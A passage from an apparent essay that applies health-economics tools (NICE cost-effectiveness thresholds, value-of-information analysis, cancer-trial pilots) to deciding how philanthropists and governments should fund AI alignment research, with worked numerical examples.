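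*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) applies the approach to the whole deal. It estimates that, if the Treasury doesn't provide extra money to cover the cost, the deal will take £44.7 billion from other NHS care by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths.

A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), objects that the calculation omits the health gains from the new medicines, the steep fall in their prices once patents expire, and benefits to the economy. AstraZeneca, for example, announced £300 million of British investment after the deal and attributed it to the new pricing. The reply also applies the same method to a recent pay settlement for hospital doctors and presents the result, 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, as absurd.

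Leaving out the benefits is a serious flaw, but including them would not necessarily make the deal good for patients. If a QALY gained costs £30,000 and a QALY displaced costs £15,000, each £30,000 spent gains one QALY and displaces two, so the net loss is still half the gross loss. The comparison with doctors' pay is a weaker argument, because a pay rise also uses money that could have bought care. That comparison could equally justify counting displaced care in more decisions rather than ignoring it in this one.

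OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* says elected ministers arguably should set the threshold, because it reflects priorities such as economic growth as well as health, but asks whether any evidence supported the new range. *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal* (Bone, 2026) reports that the government has not published its impact assessment, and that in September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal is good value.

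By November, the drug industry was saying that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those patients are much easier to count than the ones who lose other care.

### A supply-side threshold for alignment

Imagine a funder who somehow knows how much risk each of four projects would remove. The numbers are invented.

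| Project | Cost | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100M | 10 | $10M |
| B | $100M | 5 | $20M |
| C | $100M | 2 | $50M |
| D | $100M | 1 | $100M |

With $300 million, the funder supports A, B and C, which together remove 17 basis points. C is the least productive of the three, so the threshold is $50 million per basis point.

Suppose someone proposes project E, which would cost $100 million and remove 1.5 basis points. That is about $67 million per basis point, so the funder should reject it. Paying for E would mean dropping C, and the total removed would fall from 17 to 16.5 basis points.

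With $400 million, the funder would already be supporting D too, and the threshold would be $100 million. E now passes and replaces D, raising the total from 18 to 18.5 basis points. E is the same project in both cases, but the funder's decision changes because the money would otherwise have gone to something worse.

Once E replaces D, the threshold falls to about $67 million, because E is now the weakest project in the portfolio. A supply-side threshold therefore rises when the budget grows and falls when better ideas arrive. It depends on the particular funder and time, so it can't be taken from a general estimate of what safety is worth.

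A cost-effectiveness threshold would be much harder to estimate for alignment research than for the NHS. Claxton's team could compare 152 local bodies that spent different amounts and had different death rates. Researchers can't compare outcomes across worlds with different alignment budgets, and they have no record of any catastrophes that alignment spending prevented.

In 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang suggested how much philanthropists might pay to reduce existential risk. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million for a robustly estimated reduction of one basis point, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the work but thought it could deserve further research and some seed money.

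These prices were derived by working backwards from one project that people had recently decided was worth funding. A friend of Zhang's got similar, slightly lower figures by dividing the money available by the risk remaining, then adjusting because the next project is usually worse than the average one. For example, $50 billion divided by a 10% risk (1,000 basis points) is $50 million per basis point before any adjustment.

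Both methods are rough versions of a supply-side threshold, because they start from what philanthropists can afford. A year later, Zhang thought the true price was probably higher than estimated, and worried about others basing large decisions on the numbers. The numbers also cover every existential risk, including disasters that humanity survives but that permanently destroy most of its potential.

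### What would people pay?

The demand-side calculation starts with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more.

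One basis point of extinction risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for everybody. For the 340 million people in the United States, the calculation is:

Expected deaths: 340,000,000 × 0.0001 = 34,000

Value of preventing them: 34,000 × $10 million = $340 billion

This amounts to $1,000 per person. It leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born, and including them would give a higher figure. Even without them, $340 billion is between 340 and 3,400 times Zhang's prices, and 6,800 times the $50 million threshold in the example.

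The gap exists mainly because nobody collects the $1,000. People get the same protection from alignment research whether or not they pay for it, so most leave it to others. A few philanthropists are spending their own money on a benefit that hundreds of millions of people would share. The NHS is different because taxpayers both fund it and use it, and they can vote for a government that will spend more.

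If governments did collect the money, the gap would shrink, because a much larger budget would use up the cheap projects and raise the supply-side threshold. An economist would want the budget to keep growing until one more basis point cost as much as people were willing to pay for it, at which point the two thresholds would be equal.

Part of the gap may also exist because nobody can buy a basis point for $100 million. Zhang's prices represent what a philanthropist should be willing to pay, but they don't show that anything is available at that price.

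### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used the value of a statistical life to ask how large the whole budget should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models people who can give up some of their income to reduce a single risk of extinction about ten years away. In the baseline case:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
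- Half of it, or 50 basis points, cannot be removed at any price.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, or 25 basis points.
- A life is worth $10 million today, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the others.

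The zeros come from cases in which the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at its baseline value, Jones's answer is to spend nothing. A 0.1% risk is well within the range of expert disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, while specialists put it at 1.1%.

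There also seems to be a problem with the baseline result itself. Jones values the life that an average person would have left after ten years at roughly 120 times a year's consumption, after discounting, and the model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing. The cost and benefit per person are then:

Cost: 10 years × 15.8% = 1.58 years of income

Benefit: (1% − 0.67%) × 120 = 0.40 years of income

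People would be paying about four times what they get back, probably because Jones's condition for the best level of spending counts the risk reduction from ten years of payments but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. The averages from the 10 million runs would have the same problem.

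This does not show that safety research is poor value, because the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Jones had no data on effectiveness and tried values across almost the whole possible range. His baseline assumption implies that the first basis point costs about 2.9% of a year's GDP, or roughly $900 billion for the United States. Zhang's prices are 900 to 9,000 times lower. If even $10 billion of work is available at $1 billion per basis point, it is worth far more than it costs under Jones's own model.

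Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He may be right that current spending is too low, but showing this requires evidence that the money can buy safety at a reasonable price, not just a high value of life. The model also does little to help rank research directions, because it treats everything that might reduce the risk, from interpretability research to international agreements, as one activity with one level of effectiveness.

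### Which threshold should a funder use?

A philanthropist with a fixed budget should use the supply-side threshold. Suppose the funder with $300 million considers project F, which costs $100 million and removes a thousandth of a basis point. That is $100 billion per basis point, which is below the demand-side value of $340 billion. But F would displace project C, so the funder would remove 0.001 basis points instead of two. The demand-side threshold wouldn't help the funder choose between projects because almost any project would meet it.

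The demand-side value is useful for deciding how big the budget should be. Raising the budget from $300 million to $400 million would fund project D, which removes one basis point. A government that believed this estimate and valued a basis point at $340 billion should readily provide the extra $100 million. It should not tell the funder to approve projects at up to $340 billion per basis point while leaving the budget at $300 million. Critics of the NICE deal similarly complain that the government raised the price the NHS will pay without providing the money.

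If all the proposals arrive together, the funder can rank them by basis points per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out, so it doesn't need a threshold. In the example, this selects A, B and C, and the $50 million threshold just describes where the list stopped. AISI's Alignment Project could have worked this way, because it had hundreds of applications to compare at once. Coefficient Giving considers many proposals as they come in and has to answer one before seeing the next, so it needs some idea of what else the money could do, even if it never writes down a figure.

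Ranking by a simple ratio can select the wrong projects when projects are large or come in several sizes. Suppose a funder has $100 million and two options. One costs $60 million and removes 6.6 basis points, and the other costs $100 million and removes 10. The cheaper project has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves $40 million unspent and removes 3.4 fewer basis points.

Suppose project C also comes in a $200 million version that removes three basis points. Its average cost is $67 million per basis point, but the second $100 million removes only one of the three. The funder should compare spending that second $100 million on C with its other options, much as an ICER compares a treatment with the next best alternative.

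### Several funders, growing budgets and scarce people

When several funders support the same field, each one's threshold depends on what the others do. Suppose one funder has $300 million and another has $100 million. Together they can pay for all four original projects, so the joint threshold is $100 million per basis point. If the larger funder looks only at its own budget, it will use a threshold of $50 million per basis point and reject project E. That does no harm if the smaller funder hears about E and supports it instead of D. If nobody else sees the proposal, the field loses half a basis point.

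The same reasoning affects how much credit a funder can take. If the larger funder spends $100 million on C, which the smaller funder would otherwise have paid for, the smaller funder can now afford D. The larger funder's money has in effect paid for D, so it can take credit for the one basis point that D removes rather than the two that C removes.

A funder with a growing budget must also decide when to spend. A funder with $300 million this year might expect its threshold to reach $100 million per basis point next year, when it has more money. Project E, at $67 million per basis point, fails this year's test but is better than what the funder expects to buy next year. If the funder can bring some of next year's money forward, it should fund E now. If much better projects are likely to appear soon, it should instead save some of this year's money for them. Coefficient Giving's AI spending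 has grown so fast that a threshold based on its 2024 grants would probably be far too strict today.

Money may not be the limit at all. Coefficient Giving's staff say they are short of people to investigate grants, so the relevant cost of a grant includes their time. Consider two proposals:

| | Cost | Staff time | Basis points | Per $100M | Per week of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grant | $100M | 10 weeks | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
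| Small grant | $10M | 5 weeks | 0.3 | 3 | 0.06 |

The small grant removes more risk per dollar, but the large one removes more than three times as much risk per week of work. A funder with plenty of money and few investigators should start with the large grant. If both are scarce, the funder has to set a value on a dollar and on a week of work, then weigh each proposal's benefits against the dollars and weeks it uses.

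A shortage of researchers causes a similar problem at a later stage. If a new interpretability team hires five people away from AI control, the grant's opportunity cost includes what they would have achieved there. Their salaries are a poor guide to that loss, because they reflect what it takes to hire someone, which can be far less than the research is worth.

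## How does value-of-information analysis rank research, and has it worked in health?

Health systems can also use a cost-effectiveness threshold to decide which studies are worth funding, through a method called value-of-information (VOI) analysis. Analysts estimate how likely the health system is to choose the wrong treatment based on current evidence, how much the mistake would cost, and how much of that cost a study would avoid. They can then compare studies in different fields, such as a cancer trial and a study of eye screening, on the same scale.

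### What would certainty be worth?

Suppose a new treatment costs £4,000 more per patient than the old one, and the threshold is £25,000 per QALY. The new treatment has a 60% chance of adding 0.2 QALYs per patient, which gives a net benefit of (0.2 × £25,000) − £4,000 = £1,000, and a 40% chance of adding only 0.12 QALYs, which gives −£1,000. The old treatment is the comparator, so its net benefit is 0.

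A health system that has to choose today should adopt the new treatment, because its expected net benefit is positive. If the health system could learn the truth first, it would adopt the new treatment only when that was the right choice:

Deciding now: (0.6 × £1,000) − (0.4 × £1,000) = £200 per patient

Deciding with perfect information: (0.6 × £1,000) + (0.4 × £0) = £600 per patient

The difference, £400, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It equals the expected cost of a wrong decision, since there is a 40% chance of losing £1,000.

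Andronis, Billingham and colleagues (2016), in *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*, give the general formula. If j is the treatment chosen, θ is everything uncertain and NB is net benefit, then:

EVPI = E[maxⱼ NB(j, θ)] − maxⱼ E[NB(j, θ)]

To calculate the first term, analysts find the best treatment for each possible truth and then average the results, whereas for the second they average first and then pick one treatment for every case. Real models have dozens of uncertain inputs, so analysts give each one a probability distribution and use a computer to draw thousands of possible truths.

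EVPI depends heavily on the threshold. At £35,000 per QALY, the new treatment in the example is worth adopting even if it adds only 0.12 QALYs, so no research finding would change the decision and EVPI is zero. At £15,000, it is not worth adopting even if it adds 0.2 QALYs, so EVPI is again zero. Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Priority setting for research in health care*, found the same pattern for a group of anti-clotting heart drugs. EVPI peaked where the threshold equalled the drugs' ICER, which is where the decision was closest.

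### What is a real trial worth?

No trial provides perfect information. Suppose researchers propose one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever treatment is better. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Trial favours new treatment | Trial favours old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment is better (60%) | 48% | 12% |
| Old treatment is better (40%) | 8% | 32% |

If the trial favours the new treatment, the health system adopts it. Across all cases, it adopts the new treatment correctly 48% of the time and mistakenly 8% of the time. If the trial favours the old treatment, the health system keeps it and gains nothing.

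Deciding after the trial: (0.48 × £1,000) − (0.08 × £1,000) = £400 per patient

That is £200 better than deciding now, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is £200 per patient. In symbols, with D for the trial's result:

EVSI = E[maxⱼ E[NB(j, θ) | D]] − maxⱼ E[NB(j, θ)]

The inner expectation is each treatment's expected net benefit once the trial's result is known, and the outer one averages over the results the trial might produce.

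All of the £200 comes from the 44% chance that the trial favours the old treatment, because otherwise the health system does what it would have done anyway. A trial that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it favoured the old treatment, each treatment would be equally likely to be the better one, and the health system would have no reason to change its choice.

The starting probability matters just as much. If the new treatment had a 90% chance of being better, the trial that is right 80% of the time would also be worth nothing, because one unfavourable result would not outweigh the existing evidence. The analyst therefore has to quantify the current uncertainty before calculating the value of a trial.

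### From one patient to a budget

A trial's findings can guide the treatment of every later patient at no extra research cost, so analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients affected while the decision stands. Subtracting the cost of the study gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). If 10,000 patients will need treatment after the trial reports, and the trial costs £1.2 million:

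ENBS = (10,000 × £200) − £1,200,000 = £800,000

The trial is worth funding. EVPI for the same patients is £4 million, so any study costing more than that would be a waste, however good it was. A study costing less can still lose money. A £3 million trial with the same 80% accuracy would lose £1 million.

ENBS can also help choose a trial's design. Suppose a larger trial would be right 90% of the time and cost £2.5 million. It would be worth £300 per patient, or £3 million in total, but its ENBS would be only £500,000, so the smaller trial is better value.

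The number of patients often depends on a guess about how long the question will matter. If 2,000 patients a year need treatment and a better drug arrives three years after the trial reports, the findings help 6,000 people instead of 10,000. The findings are then worth £1.2 million, and the trial only breaks even. Analysts also discount patients who are treated later. For one proposed lung cancer trial, Andronis and colleagues counted 3,830 patients a year for five years, or 19,150 people. They expected results to take seven years, and discounting at 3.5% a year reduced the total to about 13,800.

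Resolving a small uncertainty can be valuable when it affects many patients. In the study by Philips and colleagues, perfect information about the heart drugs was worth only £43 per patient at a threshold of £30,000, but about £20 million in total for almost 60,000 patients a year over ten years.

Philips and colleagues argue that value-of-information analysis is a better guide to research priorities than the burden of a disease. New evidence may not change any treatment decision for a common, deadly disease, while a cheap study could settle a close decision for a rarer one.

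### Which unknown should researchers study?

Partial EVPI is the value of learning one uncertain input while the rest stay uncertain. Suppose the new treatment is worth £1,000 if its benefits last and its side effects are rare, and −£1,000 otherwise. There is a 75% chance that the benefits last and an 80% chance that side effects are rare. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, as before.

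If researchers find out only whether the benefits last, there is a 75% chance of good news. The health system then adopts the treatment, which has an expected net benefit of (0.8 × £1,000) − (0.2 × £1,000) = £600. After bad news it keeps the old treatment.

Learning whether benefits last: (0.75 × £600) − £200 = £250

Learning whether side effects are rare: (0.8 × £500) − £200 = £200

Durability is therefore the better subject for a study, if the two studies would cost the same and be equally reliable. An analyst cannot add the partial values of several inputs to get the value of learning them all. Here the partial values add up to £450, more than the £400 for learning everything, because either piece of bad news is enough to reject the treatment.

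Learning more about many of a model's inputs turns out to be worth nothing. Claxton's slides, *Value of information analysis*, show results for 27 inputs to a model of how long patients should take clopidogrel, another anti-clotting drug. Learning the drug's effect on deaths was worth 4,433 QALYs, the next most valuable input was worth 474, and more than half of the inputs were worth zero. The type of input also suggests the type of study. An uncertain treatment effect may call for a randomised trial, while researchers can often find out about costs more cheaply.

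### Should a health system wait for proof?

In the example, there is a 40% chance that the new treatment is the wrong choice. The evidence that it is better is not statistically significant by the usual standards, and many doctors would keep the old treatment until it was. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that adoption should instead depend only on expected net benefit.

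The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* argues that patients have to get one treatment or the other, and that a wrong choice is equally bad whichever treatment is current practice. In the example, keeping the old treatment loses an expected £200 per patient, or £2 million across 10,000 patients. Uncertainty matters only for the separate decision about whether to pay for more evidence.

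In another article, Claxton (1999) similarly complained that the conventional sample-size calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting more patients, so it implicitly treats the information as infinitely valuable. He later reanalysed CRASH, a trial of steroids for brain injury that stopped early after recruiting about 10,000 participants. According to his slides, a smaller trial would have reported earlier and saved more lives, and a larger one made sense only if doctors would not change their practice without a very strict level of significance.

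Claxton's argument works best when research can continue after a treatment is adopted and the adoption is easy to reverse. Often neither is true. Once NICE has recommended a drug, doctors may think it unethical to give some patients an alternative for the sake of a trial, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for one.

Suppose adoption would make the trial in the example impossible. The trial takes a year, during which 2,000 patients need treatment, and another 10,000 will need it afterwards:

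Adopt now, with no trial: 12,000 × £200 = £2.4 million

Wait for the trial: (2,000 × £0) + (10,000 × £400) − £1.2 million = £2.8 million

Waiting is better by £400,000, even though the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit today. If the trial took three years, 6,000 patients would have to wait, and adopting now would be better, at £3.2 million versus £2.8 million.

Sunk costs are another reason to wait. Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, imagine an investment that costs 4,500 and cannot be undone. It has a 40% chance of producing benefits of 400 a year forever and a 60% chance of producing 200 a year. At a 5% discount rate:

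Invest now: (280 / 0.05) − 4,500 = 1,100

Wait a year, then invest only if the benefits are large: 0.4 × [(400 / 0.05) − 4,500] / 1.05 = 1,333

The investment looks worthwhile now, but waiting is worth 233 more because it avoids spending 4,500 on an investment that turns out badly. The example optimistically assumes that the uncertainty will be resolved within a year at no cost.

Claxton has since accepted much of this. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) concludes that a positive expected net benefit is necessary but not sufficient for outright approval. NICE might instead restrict a treatment to patients in a study, or even reject it for now, if approval would block valuable research or commit money the NHS could not recover. The paper applies the same reasoning to treatments that need no new equipment, because the NHS often pays for a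 drug years before most of the health gains arrive. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since some patients will die or deteriorate before the results come in.

Given these objections, a health system has to include the option of deciding later when it compares expected values, but it still doesn't need the significance test.

### Two British pilots

The NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds studies that the health service needs, commissioned a test of VOI in its own priority setting. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) describes the test. The topics were screening for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease; manual therapy for asthma and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease; and low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections.

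Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks, and the team met the programme's existing deadlines. The programme's panels received short reports on the uncertainty in each treatment decision, the value of further evidence, and the kind of study that might provide it.

Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, did something similar for NICE. They mostly reused models from earlier appraisals, so the initial work took only four weeks. Their six topics were:

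- screening for macular degeneration
- the heart drugs that Philips and colleagues also studied
- clopidogrel and dipyridamole for preventing further strokes and heart attacks
- antiviral drugs for flu
- a new method of cervical screening
- drugs for multiple sclerosis

EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for cervical screening to £865 million for clopidogrel and dipyridamole in stroke patients. The team concluded that more research on the screening method should not be a priority, although the original appraisal had recommended it. The gap is about 300-fold, so the order of these two topics would hold even with considerable error in the models. But EVPI is only an upper limit on the value of further research, so the analysis ranked questions rather than studies that NICE could recommend. The team also warned that omitting a relevant treatment from a model can substantially change the value of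 research even when it doesn't change the adoption decision.

The pilots showed that analysts could do the work in time. According to *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the British committees found the results interesting and potentially useful, but the results had no effect on their funding decisions. Committee members were unfamiliar with the methods, and some doubted the quality or relevance of the models. In his slides, Claxton called VOI a "cool but unfamiliar solution" for people "who didn't think they had a problem".

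### Nine cancer trials

Carlson's team ran a more direct test in the United States with SWOG, a network of cancer researchers funded by the National Cancer Institute. SWOG's executive committee scores trial proposals and decides which to send to the institute for funding.

The usual VOI analysis takes several months, which is too slow for this process, so the researchers developed simple models with at most three health states, such as alive before the cancer progresses, alive afterwards, and dead. Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues (2015) tested these models on nine old proposals in *Feasibility and acceptability of minimal modeling value of information analyses*. One researcher could model a proposal in less than a week, and the models captured the main differences in outcomes for eight of the nine.

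Between February 2015 and December 2016, the committee scored nine new proposals from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), both before and after seeing their estimated value.

| Proposed trial | Score before | Score after | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, 86 patients | 2.22 | 2.50 | −$1.1 billion |
| Gastric cancer, 219 patients | 2.50 | 3.40 | −$1.1 billion |
| Pancreatic cancer, 132 patients | 2.50 | 2.83 | $730 million |
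| Breast cancer, 1,000 patients | 2.50 | 2.56 | −$67 million |
| Breast cancer, 276 patients | 2.75 | 2.88 | $2.4 billion |
| Bladder cancer, 616 patients | 2.75 | 2.50 | $2.4 billion |
| Breast cancer, 60 patients | 2.88 | 3.38 | −$33 million |
| Colorectal cancer, 102 patients | 3.00 | 4.00 | −$2.1 billion |
| Cancer of unknown origin, 600 patients | 4.00 | 4.00 | $16.4 billion |

Eight scores changed, and seven of those got worse. The gastric cancer trial fell from joint second to seventh in the ranking, and the bladder cancer trial rose from joint fifth to joint first. But no proposal moved between approval and rejection.

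The committee also did not rank the trials by their estimated value. The trial with by far the highest estimated value, for cancer of unknown origin, had the worst score before the committee saw that estimate and was joint worst afterwards. A trial with an estimated value of −$1.1 billion finished joint first. Carlson and colleagues found no association between a trial's estimated value and the change in its score. They report a statistically significant difference between the rankings before and after (p = 0.03), but the test they used detects a general shift in one direction, and most of the scores had got worse. The study also had no comparison group, so some scores might have changed after any second discussion.

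The negative values arise because the researchers assumed doctors would choose treatments on health benefits alone. A successful trial could then lead doctors to prescribe a very expensive drug whose benefits were worth less than its cost, even at $150,000 per QALY, so the trial would reduce net benefit. If a health system instead chose treatments by net benefit, EVSI could never be below zero, because the system could ignore the trial's findings.

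Investigators complained that this punished them for drug prices they did not control. The researchers added a version that left out treatment costs, in which every trial had a positive value, from $130 million to $16.5 billion. Others objected that the method was unfair to rare cancers, so the researchers also showed the value per patient. These changes made the method more acceptable but also let committee members choose between several rankings.

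Clinicians had trouble saying how uncertain they were about a new treatment, which is the most important input to the analysis. The researchers either surveyed whole disease committees, so that the optimism of those proposing a trial would count for less, or used the success rate of past SWOG trials.

In a survey at the end, 42% of the committee members who responded supported adding VOI to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Most felt able to interpret the numbers, so lack of understanding does not fully explain why the approvals stayed the same.

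### How far have funders taken it up?

Some British funders have used value-of-information (VOI) analysis for difficult or expensive decisions. Claxton's slides include the example of group B streptococcus, a dangerous infection in newborn babies, where VOI informed plans for a trial that would take a large share of the programme's budget. But Andronis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that VOI was not part of the normal process for choosing research.

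*Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a literature review, covers 78 studies published between 2000 and 2020. Only six (8%) relied on quantitative approaches such as value-of-information analysis, while 57 relied on methods such as expert surveys and consensus workshops.

Academics have been keener, though they often leave out the analysis a funder most needs. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (Thorn, Coast and Andronis, 2015) found 86 applied studies that calculated EVPI for a whole population, of which only seven also calculated EVSI. Few gave figures for the cost of research, yet 66 of the 86 leaned towards doing more. One study with an EVPI of £10.7 million recommended further research, while another with an EVPI of £10.76 million did not. Both could be right, because the research needed to answer the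 two questions might differ in cost and accuracy, but EVPI alone is not enough to tell.

Recent uses of VOI in health research are modest. In 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added a VOI criterion for deciding which ways of running trials deserve further study. It encourages more research on a recruitment method if the potential gain is at least 4.71 extra recruits per 1,000 participants. This threshold is the current median, so about half of the methods meet it. *Developing the research roadmap together*, also from 2026, describes VOI as one tool for setting priorities for surgery on childhood cancers, alongside systematic reviews and consultation with patients.

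In a separate review of the barriers, Andronis points to doubts about whether the results are valid and whether funders should use them to set priorities. The time an analysis takes is another common explanation, but a weaker one for large trials. One prostate cancer trial that Andronis and colleagues analysed needed a grant of £2.54 million, far more than six weeks of an analyst's time would cost. Carlson and colleagues think the remaining barriers are mainly cultural.

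Claxton's slides also suggest an institutional reason. VOI assumes that somebody is responsible for both choosing treatments and funding research. NICE decides which treatments the NHS should use but has no research budget, so it can only recommend studies. Research funders choose studies without much regard for the decisions NICE has to make, and NICE has approved treatments without giving much weight to the research that approval might prevent.

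## Can value-of-information analysis be applied to alignment research?

Value-of-information analysis applies fairly directly to alignment research when a funder is choosing between existing directions. Suppose two directions cost $100 million each and the funder can afford only one. Direction X is certain to cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 basis points. Direction Y has a 30% chance of cutting it by 10 basis points and a 70% chance of achieving nothing, so its expected cut is 3 basis points and the funder picks X.

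If the funder could first find out whether Y works, it would switch to Y whenever the answer was yes:

Deciding now: 4 basis points

Deciding with perfect information: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 4) = 5.8 basis points

The information is worth 1.8 basis points, because it gives the funder a 30% chance of doing 6 basis points better. At $50 million per basis point, the threshold in the earlier example, the funder should pay up to $90 million for it.

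If Y had only a 3% chance of working, the same information would be worth 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 basis points, or $9 million. If Y could never cut the risk by more than 3 basis points, the funder would pick X whatever it learned, so information about Y would be worth nothing.

An imperfect study loses more of its value when the research direction it tests is unlikely to work. Suppose a pilot project gives the right answer about Y 80% of the time. If Y starts with a 30% chance of working, the pilot is worth 0.88 basis points, about half the value of knowing for certain whether Y works. The pilot is worth nothing if Y starts with a 3% chance, because a favourable result would raise that chance only to about 11%, and the funder should switch to Y only above 40%. To change the decision in that case, a pilot would have to be right about 96% of the time.

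### Testing a method and inventing one

Much alignment research aims to invent a method rather than test one. Suppose Y doesn't exist yet, and a research programme has a 30% chance of producing it. Success would let the funder replace X with Y, which is 6 basis points better, so the programme is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 basis points before its cost. Finding out whether an existing Y works was worth the same amount.

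The two answers match only while Y is unlikely enough that the funder would otherwise choose X:

| Chance of success | Value of learning whether Y works | Value of trying to invent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 |

If Y has more than a 40% chance of working, a funder who already has it would choose it without a study, so a study helps only by catching the cases where Y fails. The study is worth nothing if Y is certain to work. But if Y doesn't exist and researchers are certain they can invent it, paying them is worth the full 6 basis points. An analyst who applied the EVPI formula to inventive research would therefore undervalue the most promising projects.

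The bigger problem is finding evidence for the 30%. When clinicians struggled to say how likely a new cancer treatment was to work, Carlson's team could use the success rate of past SWOG trials. Nobody has a comparable record for alignment methods that don't exist yet. The closest substitute may be the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which organises about 800 links and includes work that didn't succeed. To get a success rate from it, someone would have to count the attempts and define success, since papers and benchmark scores are only surrogates for lower risk.

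Failure is also harder to interpret in alignment research than in drug trials. A large trial that finds no benefit is good evidence against a drug, but a team that fails to invent something in two years might have succeeded with another year. If one reasonable person puts the chance of success at 3% and another at 30%, their estimates of the programme's expected value differ tenfold, and early results may do little to narrow that gap.

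Some projects both inform a choice and create a new option. For example, an interpretability team might discover that a monitor in an existing AI control scheme doesn't work, and then build a better one. The analyst should value the discovery and the new monitor separately, because the discovery's value depends on how likely the funder is to be wrong today, while the monitor's value depends on how much better it would be than the existing one.

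### Barrett's method for catastrophic risks

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, adapts EVPI to global catastrophic risks (events that could severely damage or destroy civilisation). The usual calculation requires a monetary value for the benefit. Barrett notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, and he thinks the value of a statistical life may be inappropriate at this scale. He therefore asks how much a decision-maker could spend on research before the research and the resulting action together became no more cost-effective than acting immediately.

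Let c be the cost of an option and p the annual probability of catastrophe. The subscript 0 means doing nothing and s means the most cost-effective option, while b and a mean before and after the research. If w is the most the research is worth, then at the break-even point:

(p₀ᵇ − pₛᵇ) / cₛᵇ = (p₀ᵃ − pₛᵃ) / (cₛᵃ + w)

Solving for w and taking the expectation gives Barrett's formula:

CEEVPI = E[cₛᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − pₛᵃ) / (p₀ᵇ − pₛᵇ) − cₛᵃ]

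In the example, X costs $100 million and cuts the risk by 4 basis points. With perfect information about Y, the same $100 million cuts it by 5.8 on average:

$100M × (5.8 / 4) − $100M = $45M

The funder would then pay $145 million for 5.8 basis points, or $25 million each, the same as X costs without any research. So Barrett's method avoids a price on lives but still uses the cost per basis point of the best option available beforehand as a price. The earlier answer was $90 million because the funder's threshold was $50 million per basis point, and a funder with that threshold should use the higher figure.

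The formula also needs care because Barrett's appendix treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, on the grounds that the operations are linear, and division is not linear. This makes no difference while X is the best option, because X's effect is certain. But if Y has a 60% chance of working, the funder starts out preferring Y. In the 40% of cases where Y fails, its risk reduction is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Using the ratio of the averages instead gives $100M × (7.6 / 6) − $100M, or about $27 million.

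Barrett also writes that research can have positive value even if the best option stays the same, but in a choice between fixed options, its average value can't be positive in that case. A study may show that X is better or worse than expected, but if the funder would pick X anyway, these surprises cancel out on average. The study could still be valuable if it led the funder to spend more or less on X, but that would be a change in the funder's decision.

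### Asteroids, nuclear war and a very large food store

Barrett illustrates the method with two ways to reduce risk. The first is to track and redirect asteroids, which he prices at $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. This would reduce the risk from visible asteroids by somewhere between 10% and 90%, but not the risk from dark comets or nuclear war. The second is to store a year's food for 7 billion people at $0.70 per person per day, or about $1.8 trillion. Storing food would reduce the risk from all three hazards, also by somewhere between 10% and 90%.

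Barrett simulated 10,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs, once with nuclear war in the analysis and once without:

| | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Better option on average | Food | Asteroid redirection |
| Its advantage in risk reduction per dollar | About 2.5 times | About 20 times |
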